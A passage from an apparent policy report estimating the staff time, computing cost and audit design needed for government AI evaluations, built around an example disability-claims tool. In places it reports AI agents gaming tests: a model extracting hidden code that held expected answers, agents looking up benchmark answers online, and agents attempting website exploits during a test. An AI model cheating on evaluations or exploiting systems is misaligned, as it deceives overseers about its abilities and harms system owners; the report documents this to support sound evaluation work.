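OPM argues for a narrow reading mainly on grounds of speed. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had treated any AI in hiring as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). If he is right, the label was discouraging agencies from using tools that could help them hire faster, although both OPM and its critics point out that agencies are not banned from using high-impact tools.

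I think the better argument is about evaluators' time. If the example government doubled its high tier from 120 uses to 240 without hiring anyone, each use would get half as much of that time. Evaluators would have less time for a disability claims tool because they would also be evaluating tools that are very unlikely to hurt anybody.

The first argument against a narrow high-risk tier is that those who sort the systems can benefit from classifying them as low-risk. An agency short of evaluators can get through its queue faster this way, and the people harmed by a bad classification are usually outside the agency. In the United States, the Chief AI Officer who oversees the classification is also responsible for promoting AI. In the EU, the seller saves money if its product is not classified as high-risk. Canada's peer reviewers provide a real check, but only from Level II upwards, so they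 never see a project that a department wrongly scores at Level I.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without getting the label. Under the American scheme, none of the seven practices then apply to it. A narrow top tier is easier to defend if the uses just below it still get moderate testing, so the example government has a middle tier.

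### Tiers for the example government

| Tier | Use cases a year | Typical uses | Depth of evaluation |
|---|---:|---|---|
| High | 120 | Recommending decisions on benefits, diagnosing patients, flagging people for fraud | Full test on the agency's own cases, independent review, monitoring |
| Middle | 280 | Summarising case files, answering the public's questions about services | System test and a smaller test of the use |
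| Low | 600 | Drafting, internal search, sorting help-desk requests | Short review that relies on existing model and system tests |

The 12% share for the high tier matches the US figure, but the split between the middle and low tiers is an assumption. The US figure covers every use on the list, including retired ones, so the share among new and changed uses may differ. Adding back the 110 disputed uses would raise the example's high tier to about 150.

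Now suppose that 5% of the low tier, or 30 systems, belongs in the high tier. There would then be 150 high-risk systems in total, and the government would have missed a fifth of them.

An audit can estimate how common the mistake is, but a small sample makes the estimate imprecise. If somebody outside the classifying agency checks 60 of the 600 low-tier files at random, they should find about three of the 30 misplaced systems. About 94% of such audits would find between one and six, and about 4% would find none. An auditor who finds three can conclude with 95% confidence only that the tier contains between about 7 and 80 misplaced systems.

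The audit also misses about 27 of the 30 misplaced systems. The auditor can find more by checking files where mistakes are likely. Suppose 150 of the low-tier files involve personal data, and 24 of the 30 misplaced systems are among them. Sixty checks drawn only from those 150 would find nine or ten. But they would give a poor estimate of the error rate for the whole tier, so a government probably wants both kinds of audit. Neither would have found the SBA's fraud pilot, because it had no file.

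### Signals other than purpose

A targeted audit needs information that doesn't depend on the agency's own label, and the US inventory has some. OMB asks whether a use involves personal data that the agency holds and which demographic variables the model uses, but not how many people the use affects. The questions about testing and monitoring apply only to deployed uses that the agency has labelled high-impact, so the inventory has the least information about the uses where a missed label would matter.

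The number of people affected matters because even a small error rate can harm many of them. If the housing website gives wrong advice to 1% of its visitors, it misinforms 10 people out of 1,000, or 10,000 out of a million. Canada suggests reviewing an assessment more often when a system serves many clients. Access to sensitive data is a warning sign even for a tool with a harmless purpose, because a meeting assistant that can open medical files can also leak them.

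Autonomy, or how much the AI can do without someone's approval, is probably the most important of these signals for AI agents. An agent carries out a task in many steps, taking actions itself, such as opening files, sending messages and updating records. Schemes based on purpose work best when a system has one purpose, but an office agent may have hundreds. An agent reported only as an everyday tool for sorting emails might also be able to open the claims database and process a claim itself.

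The EU's draft guidelines are much broader. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat it as high-risk where such uses are foreseeable. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion that could cover general chatbots and agents. The Commission would also assess linked agents as a single system when they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a provider couldn't avoid the high-risk label by splitting a benefits decision into small steps that each look procedural. This closes a loophole, but if every general assistant becomes high-risk, the label no longer helps evaluators choose between them.

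A government could instead classify an agent by its purpose, then raise its tier if its permissions warrant it. An agent that can only read benefit rules might stay in the low tier. It would move to the middle tier if it can also read claimants' files, and to the high tier if it can close a claim without approval. The inventory would have to record what each agent is allowed to do, and the agency would have to treat a new permission as a material change even when the model and stated purpose stay the same.

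## Estimating staff time

A short formula converts the example government's yearly evaluations into a number of staff:

**FTE = sum of (number in tier × hours per evaluation) ÷ productive hours per person**

An FTE, or full-time equivalent, is the work of one full-time employee for a year. The example uses 1,500 productive hours per FTE, because leave, training and meetings take up the rest. If a high-tier evaluation takes 400 hours, the government's 120 high-tier evaluations take 48,000 hours, or 32 FTE. The full estimate also counts base-model releases as another tier and includes the hours spent each year on shared tests.

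Good values for the hours are hard to find. The best-known evaluators are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. They mostly report how many weeks an evaluation lasted, but not how many people worked on it. At about 33 productive hours a week, a two-week evaluation takes 130 hours of staff time with two people and 660 with ten.

The example assumes 400 hours for a high-tier use case, 60 for the middle tier, 4 for the low tier and 600 for a base-model release, plus 20,000 hours a year to build and maintain tests. Readers can check parts of these numbers against published figures.

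### The work in one evaluation

Before anyone can test the disability agency's claims tool, officials have to decide which claims it may handle, which errors would be serious and how many of them the agency will accept.

They then need test cases. They can use past claims, but some were decided wrongly, so specialists have to check the decisions. The nearest published figure comes from medicine. *FLARE* (2026), a framework to help hospitals decide whether to adopt AI, estimates that a radiologist needs 17 to 27 minutes to label one case and a technician about four minutes to collect it. At the midpoint of that range, 200 claims would take 87 hours, and a second opinion on the 50 hardest would bring the total to 105. The estimate is for scans used to train a model, but labelling a test case takes the same kind of judgement. A disability file with years of medical letters could well take longer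 than a scan.

An engineer connects the tool to the test cases and runs them, and then somebody has to read the results. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. The result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

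When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max earlier, it used another model to screen 385 runs for cheating, and staff re-scored the clear cases by hand. Staff also read many of the failed runs and found seven faulty tasks in a set of 170. Excluding those tasks raised the model's result from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. A claims tool that returns a single recommendation has fewer ways to cheat, so ten minutes of staff time per output is probably enough. An agent that works through a claim in 50 steps would need much more.

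Tests with real users are slower because, according to *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), researchers have to get ethics approval, recruit and coordinate people, and measure how they perform. The paper argues that the work is worth it and that not every such study has to be large.

NIST's ARIA pilot gives some idea of the staff time needed. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) reports that the pilot used 51 people to attack seven AI applications and 19 to try them out in realistic conditions, while experts made over 1,500 annotations. That is ten testers and more than 200 annotations per application. The groups often disagreed. For one application, the people trying it out rated a risk at 5.0 out of 10, while the experts rated it at 3.6. For another, the experts saw more risk than the attackers did. An agency that drops one group to save time may therefore miss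 a risk. The pilot's scenarios, such as planning meals, were easier to staff than a test that takes caseworkers away from their claims.

Published figures for security work are rarely given in person-weeks, but METR's *Updates* includes two. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and two people spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI. That is roughly 100 and 200 productive hours, respectively. A vendor's claims tool is a much smaller target, so 40 hours may be enough unless the tool can also change records.

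An independent reviewer then checks the evidence, and an official records the decision and the reasons for it. Canada allows one to three months for peer review, but much of that time is probably spent waiting.

After deployment, somebody has to keep checking a sample of the tool's recommendations. The example government has 1,500 active use cases and starts or materially changes 1,000 a year, so a use case goes 18 months on average between evaluations. The staff time for each evaluation therefore has to include about 18 months of monitoring. Four hours a month might cover checking ten claims and writing a short report. If the tool's error rate rose from 2% to 10%, the expected number of errors in a three-month sample of 30 claims would rise from 0.6 to three. An evaluator would probably notice the extra errors but could not be sure that the error rate had risen.

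The table puts these tasks together for one high-tier use case.

| Task | Who does it | Low (hours) | Central (hours) | High (hours) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Define the use, the serious errors and the pass mark | Programme officials, lawyer, evaluator | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Choose or build the tests | Claims specialists, data staff | 20 | 105 | 400 |
| Run the tests | Engineer | 10 | 25 | 60 |
| Read outputs and transcripts | Evaluator, claims specialist | 15 | 35 | 125 |
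| Test with users | Evaluator, caseworkers | 15 | 60 | 150 |
| Check security and privacy | Security specialist | 20 | 40 | 200 |
| Review the evidence and write the decision | Independent reviewer, senior official | 20 | 35 | 60 |
| Monitor for 18 months | Evaluator, claims specialist | 35 | 70 | 145 |
| **Total** | | **150** | **400** | **1,200** |

Most of these entries are assumptions. The central column adds up to the starting value of 400 hours, so it shows what work 400 hours would cover but is not independent evidence for that number. In the low case, the agency already has well-labelled claims. In the high case, two specialists label each of 500 claims, and security testing takes as long as the OpenAI exercise did.

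The table also assumes that the agency tests one product. If it tested three bidders' tools before choosing one, it could use the same claims for all of them, but running the tests and reading the results three times would add 120 hours.

### The experts agencies lack

This work requires several kinds of staff, and an agency may have plenty of one kind and none of another. Claims specialists and caseworkers, who already work at the disability agency, account for about 130 of the 400 hours. Running the tests and checking security take only 65 hours but require an engineer and a security specialist.

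Officials at all five agencies that GAO studied said that limited access to technical experts, such as data scientists and software engineers, made it harder to buy AI. Limited access affected the choice of vendor for the veterans' benefits system. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which buys AI to detect unusual activity on networks, depends on experts to oversee the vendor after the contract is signed. Its officials had trouble getting data scientists and cybersecurity experts, and reported delays in completing acquisition tasks.

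GAO does not say how many experts were missing or how long the delays lasted, so its finding can't be converted into a number of full-time staff. It does suggest that a total staff count can hide a shortage of particular specialists. In the example, the 120 high-tier evaluations need 7,800 hours of engineering and security work a year, or about five full-time people. If the government had only two people for that work, they could support about 46 evaluations a year, however many claims specialists were available.

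General evaluation staff are scarce too. Ho and colleagues report that the US Treasury has over 100,000 employees but fewer than five full-time staff to evaluate its programmes. These staff would have to cover all its programmes, most of which do not involve AI.

### Building a test once and using it many times

The cost of building a test depends little on how many systems it is later used on. If a test takes *F* hours to build and *m* hours to apply to each system, then testing *n* systems takes this many hours per system:

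**hours per system = F ÷ n + m**

Suppose a shared test for benefits tools takes 1,000 hours to build and 60 hours to apply to each tool. Testing one tool would take 1,060 hours, but testing ten would take an average of 160 hours per tool.

AISI's first year shows how large *F* can be. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, reports that AISI's first sets of tests took "thousands of hours" to build. They covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society, and AISI evaluated 16 models that year. If "thousands" meant 5,000, building the tests took about 310 hours per model, and that figure falls each time AISI reuses them on another model. An agency can't use these tests to check whether a chatbot answers questions about benefit rules correctly, so it would need a similarly large amount of staff time at the start to build its own.

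A test of ordinary office work is closer to what agencies need. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including work by lawyers, nurses and government staff. Each task takes a professional seven hours on average, and experts reviewed each one about five times before it went into the set. If each review took half an hour, the reviews alone would have taken about 3,300 hours. If professionals had also done every task from scratch, the total would be about 12,500 hours. The real figure is probably between these, because the tasks come from work that professionals had already produced.

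Comparing an AI system with people costs extra. To learn how long its software tasks take people, METR paid professionals to do them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that about 460 attempts at one group of tasks yielded 286 usable results. The rest included failed attempts and attempts at tasks the study did not use. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein said those attempts cost somewhere between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that creating the tasks cost even more. The disability agency has an advantage because its records already show how long caseworkers take and how often appeals overturn their decisions.

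Over time, a test can also stop separating good models from bad ones, because a developer may train a model on the questions or the best models may all score close to 100%. An agency also has to replace any private claims it has sent to a vendor for testing, so its staff must prepare new claims each time instead of once.

Poor records can also add to staff time, because the next team to use a similar tool may have to spend hours finding a fault that an earlier team had already found. Veterans Affairs officials told GAO that they had not written down what they learned from a suicide-prevention tool they retired, although the department was buying other AI for the same purpose. FEMA officials had not documented that their damage-assessment model confused types of dwelling.

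Agencies can save engineering time by using existing tools. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that at least one government unit uses METR's platform, Hawk. Someone still has to write the questions and decide what counts as a right answer.

The 20,000 hours a year in the example also have to cover some routine checks. Quickly repeating old tests after model updates would take about 3,000 hours a year, if there are about 1,500 repeats at two hours each. Two audits a year, each covering 60 low-tier files, would take about 500 more at four hours a file. That leaves 16,500 hours for building and repairing tests, somewhat more than the upper estimate for GDPval. This seems reasonable for a government that needs tests in many fields but can borrow some of them. The low estimate of 8,000 hours applies if the government borrows most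 of its tests, and the high estimate of 40,000 applies if it writes its own for each field and replaces them often.

### Testing a new base model

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sorts AISI's tests of base models by depth. The lightest tests are automated and take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the results are worrying or surprising, staff spend another one to two weeks trying to draw out the model's full abilities and looking closely at examples. The deepest level adds full attacks by experts and sometimes studies of what people can do with the model's help, and can take several weeks. AISI called this approach its ideal and said the levels were still a work in progress.

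METR's timetable is similar. METR says it received access to GPT-5 four weeks before the release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives an assessment window of one month for a broader study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR published the results in May, two months after the window closed, so a planner who budgets only for the testing period will probably leave out much of the analysis and writing.

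These timetables apply only partly to government purchasing. AISI and METR test mainly for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or acting without human control. A purchasing body mostly wants to know whether the model is truthful, follows instructions and keeps its safeguards under pressure. Automated tests can cover more of these questions, so the work should need fewer specialists.

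But 40 releases a year is a lot to evaluate. AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine model reports for 2025. The example government could not plausibly study every release in depth, and most releases are small updates that don't need it.

An average of 600 hours per release is reasonable if some releases are tested in more depth than others. For example, the average is 600 if ten of the 40 releases are major and get 1,500 hours each (eleven people for about four weeks), while the other 30 get 300 hours each (four or five people for two weeks). If both kinds of test took a third as long, the average would be 200. If every release were tested as thoroughly as a major one, it would be 1,500. The durations have some support from AISI and METR, but the team sizes are assumptions.

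### Why the work continues after deployment

Ho and colleagues argue that most AI evaluation stops too early. Benchmarks (standard sets of questions) and attacks by testers are usually brief and take place before deployment, so they can't show whether a tool has got worse since launch or whether staff have started to use it differently. They also have no control group. An accurate diagnostic tool may still fail to reduce misdiagnoses if doctors ignore it, and only a comparison between similar doctors with and without the tool would show that.

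Colorado's labour department tested a generative AI tool that helped staff establish the facts in benefit claims. Staff liked it, and results were better than in the past, but in a randomised trial it did not produce the time savings that the researchers had expected. An agency that relied on user satisfaction or a before-and-after comparison would probably have concluded that the tool saved time. The trial did suggest that the tool might make decisions more consistent between reviewers.

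Ho and colleagues propose three levels of work for US agencies. Every AI project would report performance measures each year. More serious uses would also get quality assurance, meaning regular checks on real outputs. The vendor could carry out these checks under the contract. The most important projects would get pilots or randomised trials.

One objection to evaluation is that it slows adoption. Ho and colleagues accept that procedure for its own sake is a real risk, but argue that good evidence can also speed up the spread of tools that work, because buyers no longer have to rely on marketing. The Colorado result makes this argument fairly convincing for an expensive tool with many users, but it is less convincing for a tool that drafts meeting notes, where a trial could easily cost more than the tool.

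Monitoring that takes little staff time can also be useless. The Department of Homeland Security reported that its system for flagging suspicious travellers and cargo beat all its performance targets, but Ho and colleagues point out that none of the targets measured accuracy or false alarms. A vendor's quality reports could have the same flaw, so the 70 hours of monitoring in the example are for agency staff to check actual decisions, and don't include the vendor's own checks.

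The central values leave out trials, which are the largest possible addition. GSA's now-closed Office of Evaluation Sciences completed over 120 evaluations from 2015 onwards, or about a dozen a year for the whole federal government. The example government has 120 high-tier uses a year, so it can't run a trial for each. If it ran five trials a year and each took 1,500 hours, it would need five more FTE.

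### Hours for the example government

The starting assumption of 60 hours for a middle-tier use looks too low when the AI writes long answers. It allowed ten hours for reading 40 outputs, or 15 minutes each, but Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts needed over an hour on average to compare pieces of work. They collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, so grading one model may have taken about 2,000 hours. They also trained an automated grader, which agreed with experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts.

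A summary of a case file is simpler than most GDPval tasks, but a checker still has to read the file to notice what the summary left out. At 45 minutes each, 40 summaries take 30 hours to check, compared with ten hours at 15 minutes each. This raises the central value for the middle tier from 60 hours to 80. Testing a tool that gives short answers about opening hours would take less time, and an agency that can rely on another agency's test of the same system might need only 25 hours.

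The low tier stays at four hours, which is enough time to confirm the tier, check that the government has already tested this version of the system, see what data the system can open, and try a few examples. The low value of one hour covers little more than reading the form.

| Work | Number a year | Low (hours each) | Central (hours each) | High (hours each) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High-tier use case | 120 | 150 | 400 | 1,200 |
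| Middle-tier use case | 280 | 25 | 80 | 200 |
| Low-tier use case | 600 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Base-model release | 40 | 200 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Shared tests and routine checks | One yearly total | 8,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |

The change to the middle tier adds 5,600 hours a year, or just under four FTE. The uncertainty about the high tier matters far more, since its 120 evaluations could need 12 to 96 FTE. A government could narrow that range with fairly little effort by asking staff to log their hours by task on the first 20 evaluations.

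## Estimating computing costs

The disability agency's staff may spend 400 hours testing the claims tool, and the agency also has to pay for the tool to work through every test case. Developers usually charge for this by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. A planner can estimate the bill with one multiplication:

**cost = tasks × repeated runs × tokens per run × price per token**

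Suppose evaluators give an AI agent 100 tasks, run each task 8 times, and pay an assumed average of $2 per million tokens. If each of the 800 runs uses 10 million tokens, the test costs $16,000. At 50 million tokens per run, it costs $80,000. Testing the claims tool on 200 past claims, 8 times each, would cost only $640 if it used 200,000 tokens per run.

### Prices per token

Developers charge several prices for the same model. Output, the text a model writes, costs the most. New input costs less, and cached input, which the model has already processed, costs the least. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $40 per million tokens for output, $8 for input and $0.20 for reading cached input. OpenAI charges $50, $10 and $1 for GPT-6 Astra, and a fifth as much in each category for the smaller GPT-6 Sol.

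The mix of token types matters because an agent rereads its whole history at each step. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded eight models as they fixed software bugs. They examined the costs of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in detail and found that cached input made up most of the tokens and was the largest cost. The table assumes that 95% of tokens are cached input, 4% are new input and 1% are output. It leaves out any extra charge for storing text in the cache.

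| Model | Average price per million tokens | 800 runs of 10 million tokens | 800 runs of 50 million tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.37 | $2,960 | $14,800 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.91 | $7,280 | $36,400 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.85 | $14,800 | $74,000 |
| Assumed price | $2.00 | $16,000 | $80,000 |

So $2 per million tokens is a slightly cautious estimate for an expensive model with caching. Without caching, Fable 5.2 would average $8.32 per million tokens, and the larger test would cost about $333,000.

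Actual costs may be even lower. At the assumed price, a run that uses 50 million tokens costs $100. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of around $10 a run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and a maximum of under $60. The difference is probably partly because many runs end early, when the agent succeeds.

Token use is hard to predict for a single task. Bai and colleagues found that one run could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same task. When they asked models to forecast their own token use, the forecasts were usually too low and correlated only weakly with actual use (0.39 at best). Human ratings of task difficulty didn't help much with prediction either. A planner will probably do better by running a few tasks first, then setting a firm token limit for the rest.

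A model with a lower price per token can also cost more to run. In *OpenRUA* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest token prices of three Anthropic models. But it cost $93.30 per success, compared with $11.20 for Fable 5.1, because it failed about three quarters of its attempts and needed about four times as many steps. The average cost per attempt was about $22 for Sonnet 5 and about $8 for Fable 5.1.

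The formula also leaves out grading, which can be expensive when another model does it. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the example of PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce 20 research papers. Running one agent costs about $8,000. A cheap grading model adds $1,320, but a stronger one would add about $16,600, or about twice the cost of running the agent.

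### Repeated runs

The best public data on what agent tests cost come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many agents through the same tests and records the cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across 9 models and 9 benchmarks, or less than $2 a run. The runs were short, averaging about 115,000 tokens, but they cost about $16 per million tokens, eight times the assumed price. Some of the models were very expensive, and the recorded costs probably miss some savings from caching.

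The $40,000 paid for one attempt at each task by each agent. Hugging Face estimates that eight attempts would have cost about $320,000.

Running each task once may not show how erratic an agent is. On τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, Hugging Face reports that performance can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent must succeed on all eight runs. If an agent had the same 60% chance on every task, it would pass only about 2% of them eight times in a row. The 25% result therefore suggests that the agent handled some tasks reliably and was unpredictable on others. An unpredictable agent could give the disability agency different recommendations for two people with identical files, whereas a more consistent agent would make its mistakes on a known kind of claim.

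Repeated runs can't replace a varied set of tasks. With one run of each of 100 tasks and a true success rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Running the same 100 tasks again reduces the error from luck within each run, but not the error from which tasks the evaluators happened to choose.

### Using fewer tasks

Evaluators can greatly shorten question-and-answer tests. HELM, a large set of such tests from 2022, cost up to $10,926 for a single model. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes a version that needs up to 200 times less computing and still ranks models in nearly the same order. It starts every model on a small test and uses more computing only on those that do well, since the exact rank of a poor model rarely matters. This works because a small share of HELM's many questions is enough to tell the models apart. According to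 Hugging Face, shortening tests of this kind usually reduces computing by a factor of 100 to 200.

Agent benchmarks can be shortened by a factor of only about 2 to 3.5, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026). Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, because a task that every agent passes or every agent fails can't separate good agents from bad ones. This removed 44% to 70% of each benchmark, which strictly works out to a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. There is much less to cut because an agent benchmark often has only 50 to 300 tasks. Each remaining task still requires a long run, and the result depends on the software around the model as well as on the model.

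Ndzomga's shorter tests preserved agents' rankings fairly well but were much worse at predicting their scores on the full test. He advises against the method for absolute claims about what an agent can do, or when testing only a few agents. Both cautions apply to the disability agency, which needs to know how often the tool is wrong and may test only three products. A central purchasing body that puts 40 base-model releases a year through the same tests could save more. It would first need to run five to ten agents on every task, and would still need the full test for any safety standard with a fixed pass mark.

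### How the token limit changes the score

Evaluators partly choose how many tokens each run uses, and their choice affects the result as well as the cost. In early 2026, AISI and the security firm Irregular gave agents private hacking tasks with much higher token limits than usual. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million allowed the agents to solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain cost about twice as much as the one before.

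The token limit strongly affects estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a stated success rate. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million raised the estimated horizon of the most capable models on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. These horizons use an 80% success rate, so they aren't directly comparable with METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used 50%.

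Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A planner can use this as a rough guide to tokens per run, although AISI has tested the pattern only for hacking and software tasks.

More computing helps much less on some other kinds of work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the limits on five public benchmarks for six models:

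| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
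| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software are small partly because the limits were already high. But HealthBench's usual limit was tiny, and raising it more than 600-fold still made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The claims tool has no such way to check its work on a disability claim, so its results may well be closer to those on HealthBench than to those of a hacking agent.

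McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit many answers and counted the run as a success if any of them was right, which also suits hacking better than claims. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was almost twice as large when they told the model whether each answer was correct. A hacker finds out whether an attack worked and can try again, but a caseworker gets one recommendation and doesn't know whether it is right.

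Other researchers have found little benefit from higher token limits. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), two unnamed models achieved most of their successes on hacking tasks with under 2.5 million tokens, and the gains slowed sharply after 150,000. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* also found that most models levelled off far below their limits. Kapoor and colleagues found that asking models to reason more lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. The age of the models probably explains part of the disagreement. According to AISI, models released since November 2025 make much better use of a large budget than earlier ones, at least for hacking.

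### Falling prices and rising bills

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimate that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

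If both trends continued, an agency that spent $16,000 on a test this year could test an equally capable model next year for $1,600 to $3,200, but testing the newest model could cost $48,000 to $288,000. The second range is very uncertain because the paper's samples include only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. The fall in prices is also uncertain for software engineering, where the data are consistent with no fall.

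Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons a computing bill might rise. Models may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or the computing for a task may cost more relative to paying a person to do it. Only the second makes AI less attractive as a substitute for paid work, so a rising bill doesn't necessarily mean worse value.

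The falling price matters more to a buyer, because most agencies don't need the most capable model for most jobs. A buyer should also test with the same token limit that staff will have. If the vendor's product uses at most 200,000 tokens on a claim, a test that allows 50 million would measure a different and much more expensive product. If the vendor later raises or lowers the limit, the agency should treat this as a material change.

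A body such as AISI or CAISI that looks for the worst case has to keep up with the rising cost of evaluations, because it needs to know what the newest model could do for an attacker with plenty of money. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier 2025), a talk by an Epoch AI researcher, argues that thorough tests of new abilities may cost millions of dollars a year, but that those abilities soon become cheap enough for many people to use. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, an attack that costs $1,000 in tokens today would cost $100 to $200 a year from now. An expensive test can therefore give a government some warning before many people can afford such an attack.

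Methods that use less compute can do part of this job. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) compares a full evaluation (five runs of each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens a run) with a statistical estimate based on 20 runs that stop at 1 million tokens. The short runs were enough to tell one generation of models from the next. But new models also solved new tasks, and those were hard to predict from limited data. A worst-case evaluator could therefore use short runs to decide which models need the full evaluation, but not to rule out a dangerous ability.

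### Secure test environments

Testing an agent also requires a safe place for it to act. An agent that can update claims must not touch real claims during a test, so evaluators need a copy of the system with invented claimants. They also have to restrict the agent's internet access. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks, and others that used the wrong credit card in simulated flight bookings. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report about AI agents that attempted exploits on its website during a third party's test.

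Most of the cost of containment is probably engineering time. Before Kapoor and colleagues built their shared system, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week. Their system runs tests in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines (isolated computers simulated in a data centre), and they call building it a "significant engineering project". Very long runs add work, because a crash after 40 million tokens wastes most of the money spent on the run. Cutting off the internet can also make a test less realistic, so evaluators may have to build copies of the websites an agent would normally use.

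Machine time costs much less. At an assumed $0.50 an hour, 800 runs of three hours each would cost $1,200. A government may also want its own isolated server for tests with files that can't leave its network. Hugging Face uses $2.50 an hour as the price of one H100, a chip for running large models. At that price, keeping eight of them running all year would cost about $175,000, however much the government used them. Such a server would work only for models that the government can run on its own machines. For models it reaches through a developer's service, it may pay extra to choose where the computing takes place. Anthropic, for example, charges 10% more to keep Fable 5.2's processing in the United States.

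### Computing for the example government

The example assumes that a quarter of the government's 120 high-tier use cases are agents and the rest are tools that give one answer, like the claims tool. It uses the price of $2 per million tokens throughout. The numbers of tasks, runs and tokens are also assumptions.

| Work | Number a year | Tasks × runs × tokens per run | Cost each | Cost a year |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
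| High-tier tool | 90 | 200 × 8 × 200,000 | $640 | $57,600 |
| High-tier agent | 30 | 100 × 8 × 10 million | $16,000 | $480,000 |
| Middle-tier use case | 280 | 40 × 3 × 100,000 | $24 | $6,720 |
| Low-tier use case | 600 | A few examples | $1 | $600 |
| Quick repeat after a model update | 1,500 | 40 × 3 × 100,000 | $24 | $36,000 |
| Minor base-model release | 30 | 100 × 8 × 10 million | $16,000 | $480,000 |
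| Major base-model release | 10 | 100 × 8 × 50 million | $80,000 | $800,000 |
| Virtual machines and one isolated server | | | | $259,200 |
| **Total** | | | | **About $2.1 million** |

The 40 base-model releases and 30 agents account for over 80% of the total computing cost. The other 970 use cases and all the quick repeats together cost about $100,000.

With GPT-6 Sol's average price of $0.37 and no isolated server, the total would fall to about $430,000. If the agents and the major releases needed five times the tokens and machine time, the total would rise to about $7.4 million. Even that could be too low if the government looked for worst cases itself instead of relying on a national institute.

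To compare these costs with salaries, suppose one FTE costs the government $200,000 a year, or about $133 per productive hour. The 400 hours for a high-tier evaluation then cost about $53,000. Computing adds about 1% to that for the claims tool, so a computing shortage is very unlikely to delay its evaluation. For a high-tier agent, computing adds about 30%.

Evaluating a major base-model release takes 1,500 hours of staff time, which cost $200,000, and $80,000 of computing. The two costs would be equal if each run used 125 million tokens. Evaluators have already used more than that for the hardest tasks. AISI cites a test by Epoch AI in which a model used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild existing software from scratch. If 800 runs each used 1 billion tokens, computing would cost $1.6 million, eight times as much as staff time.

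## Securing access to models and systems

Evaluators can test only what a vendor gives them access to. For the disability agency's claims tool, access could range from a login on the vendor's website to a full record of how the tool handled each claim. More access usually makes an evaluation cheaper or more convincing, but it also exposes more of what the vendor wants to protect. An agency should therefore know what it would learn from each kind of access before asking for it.

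### Levels of access

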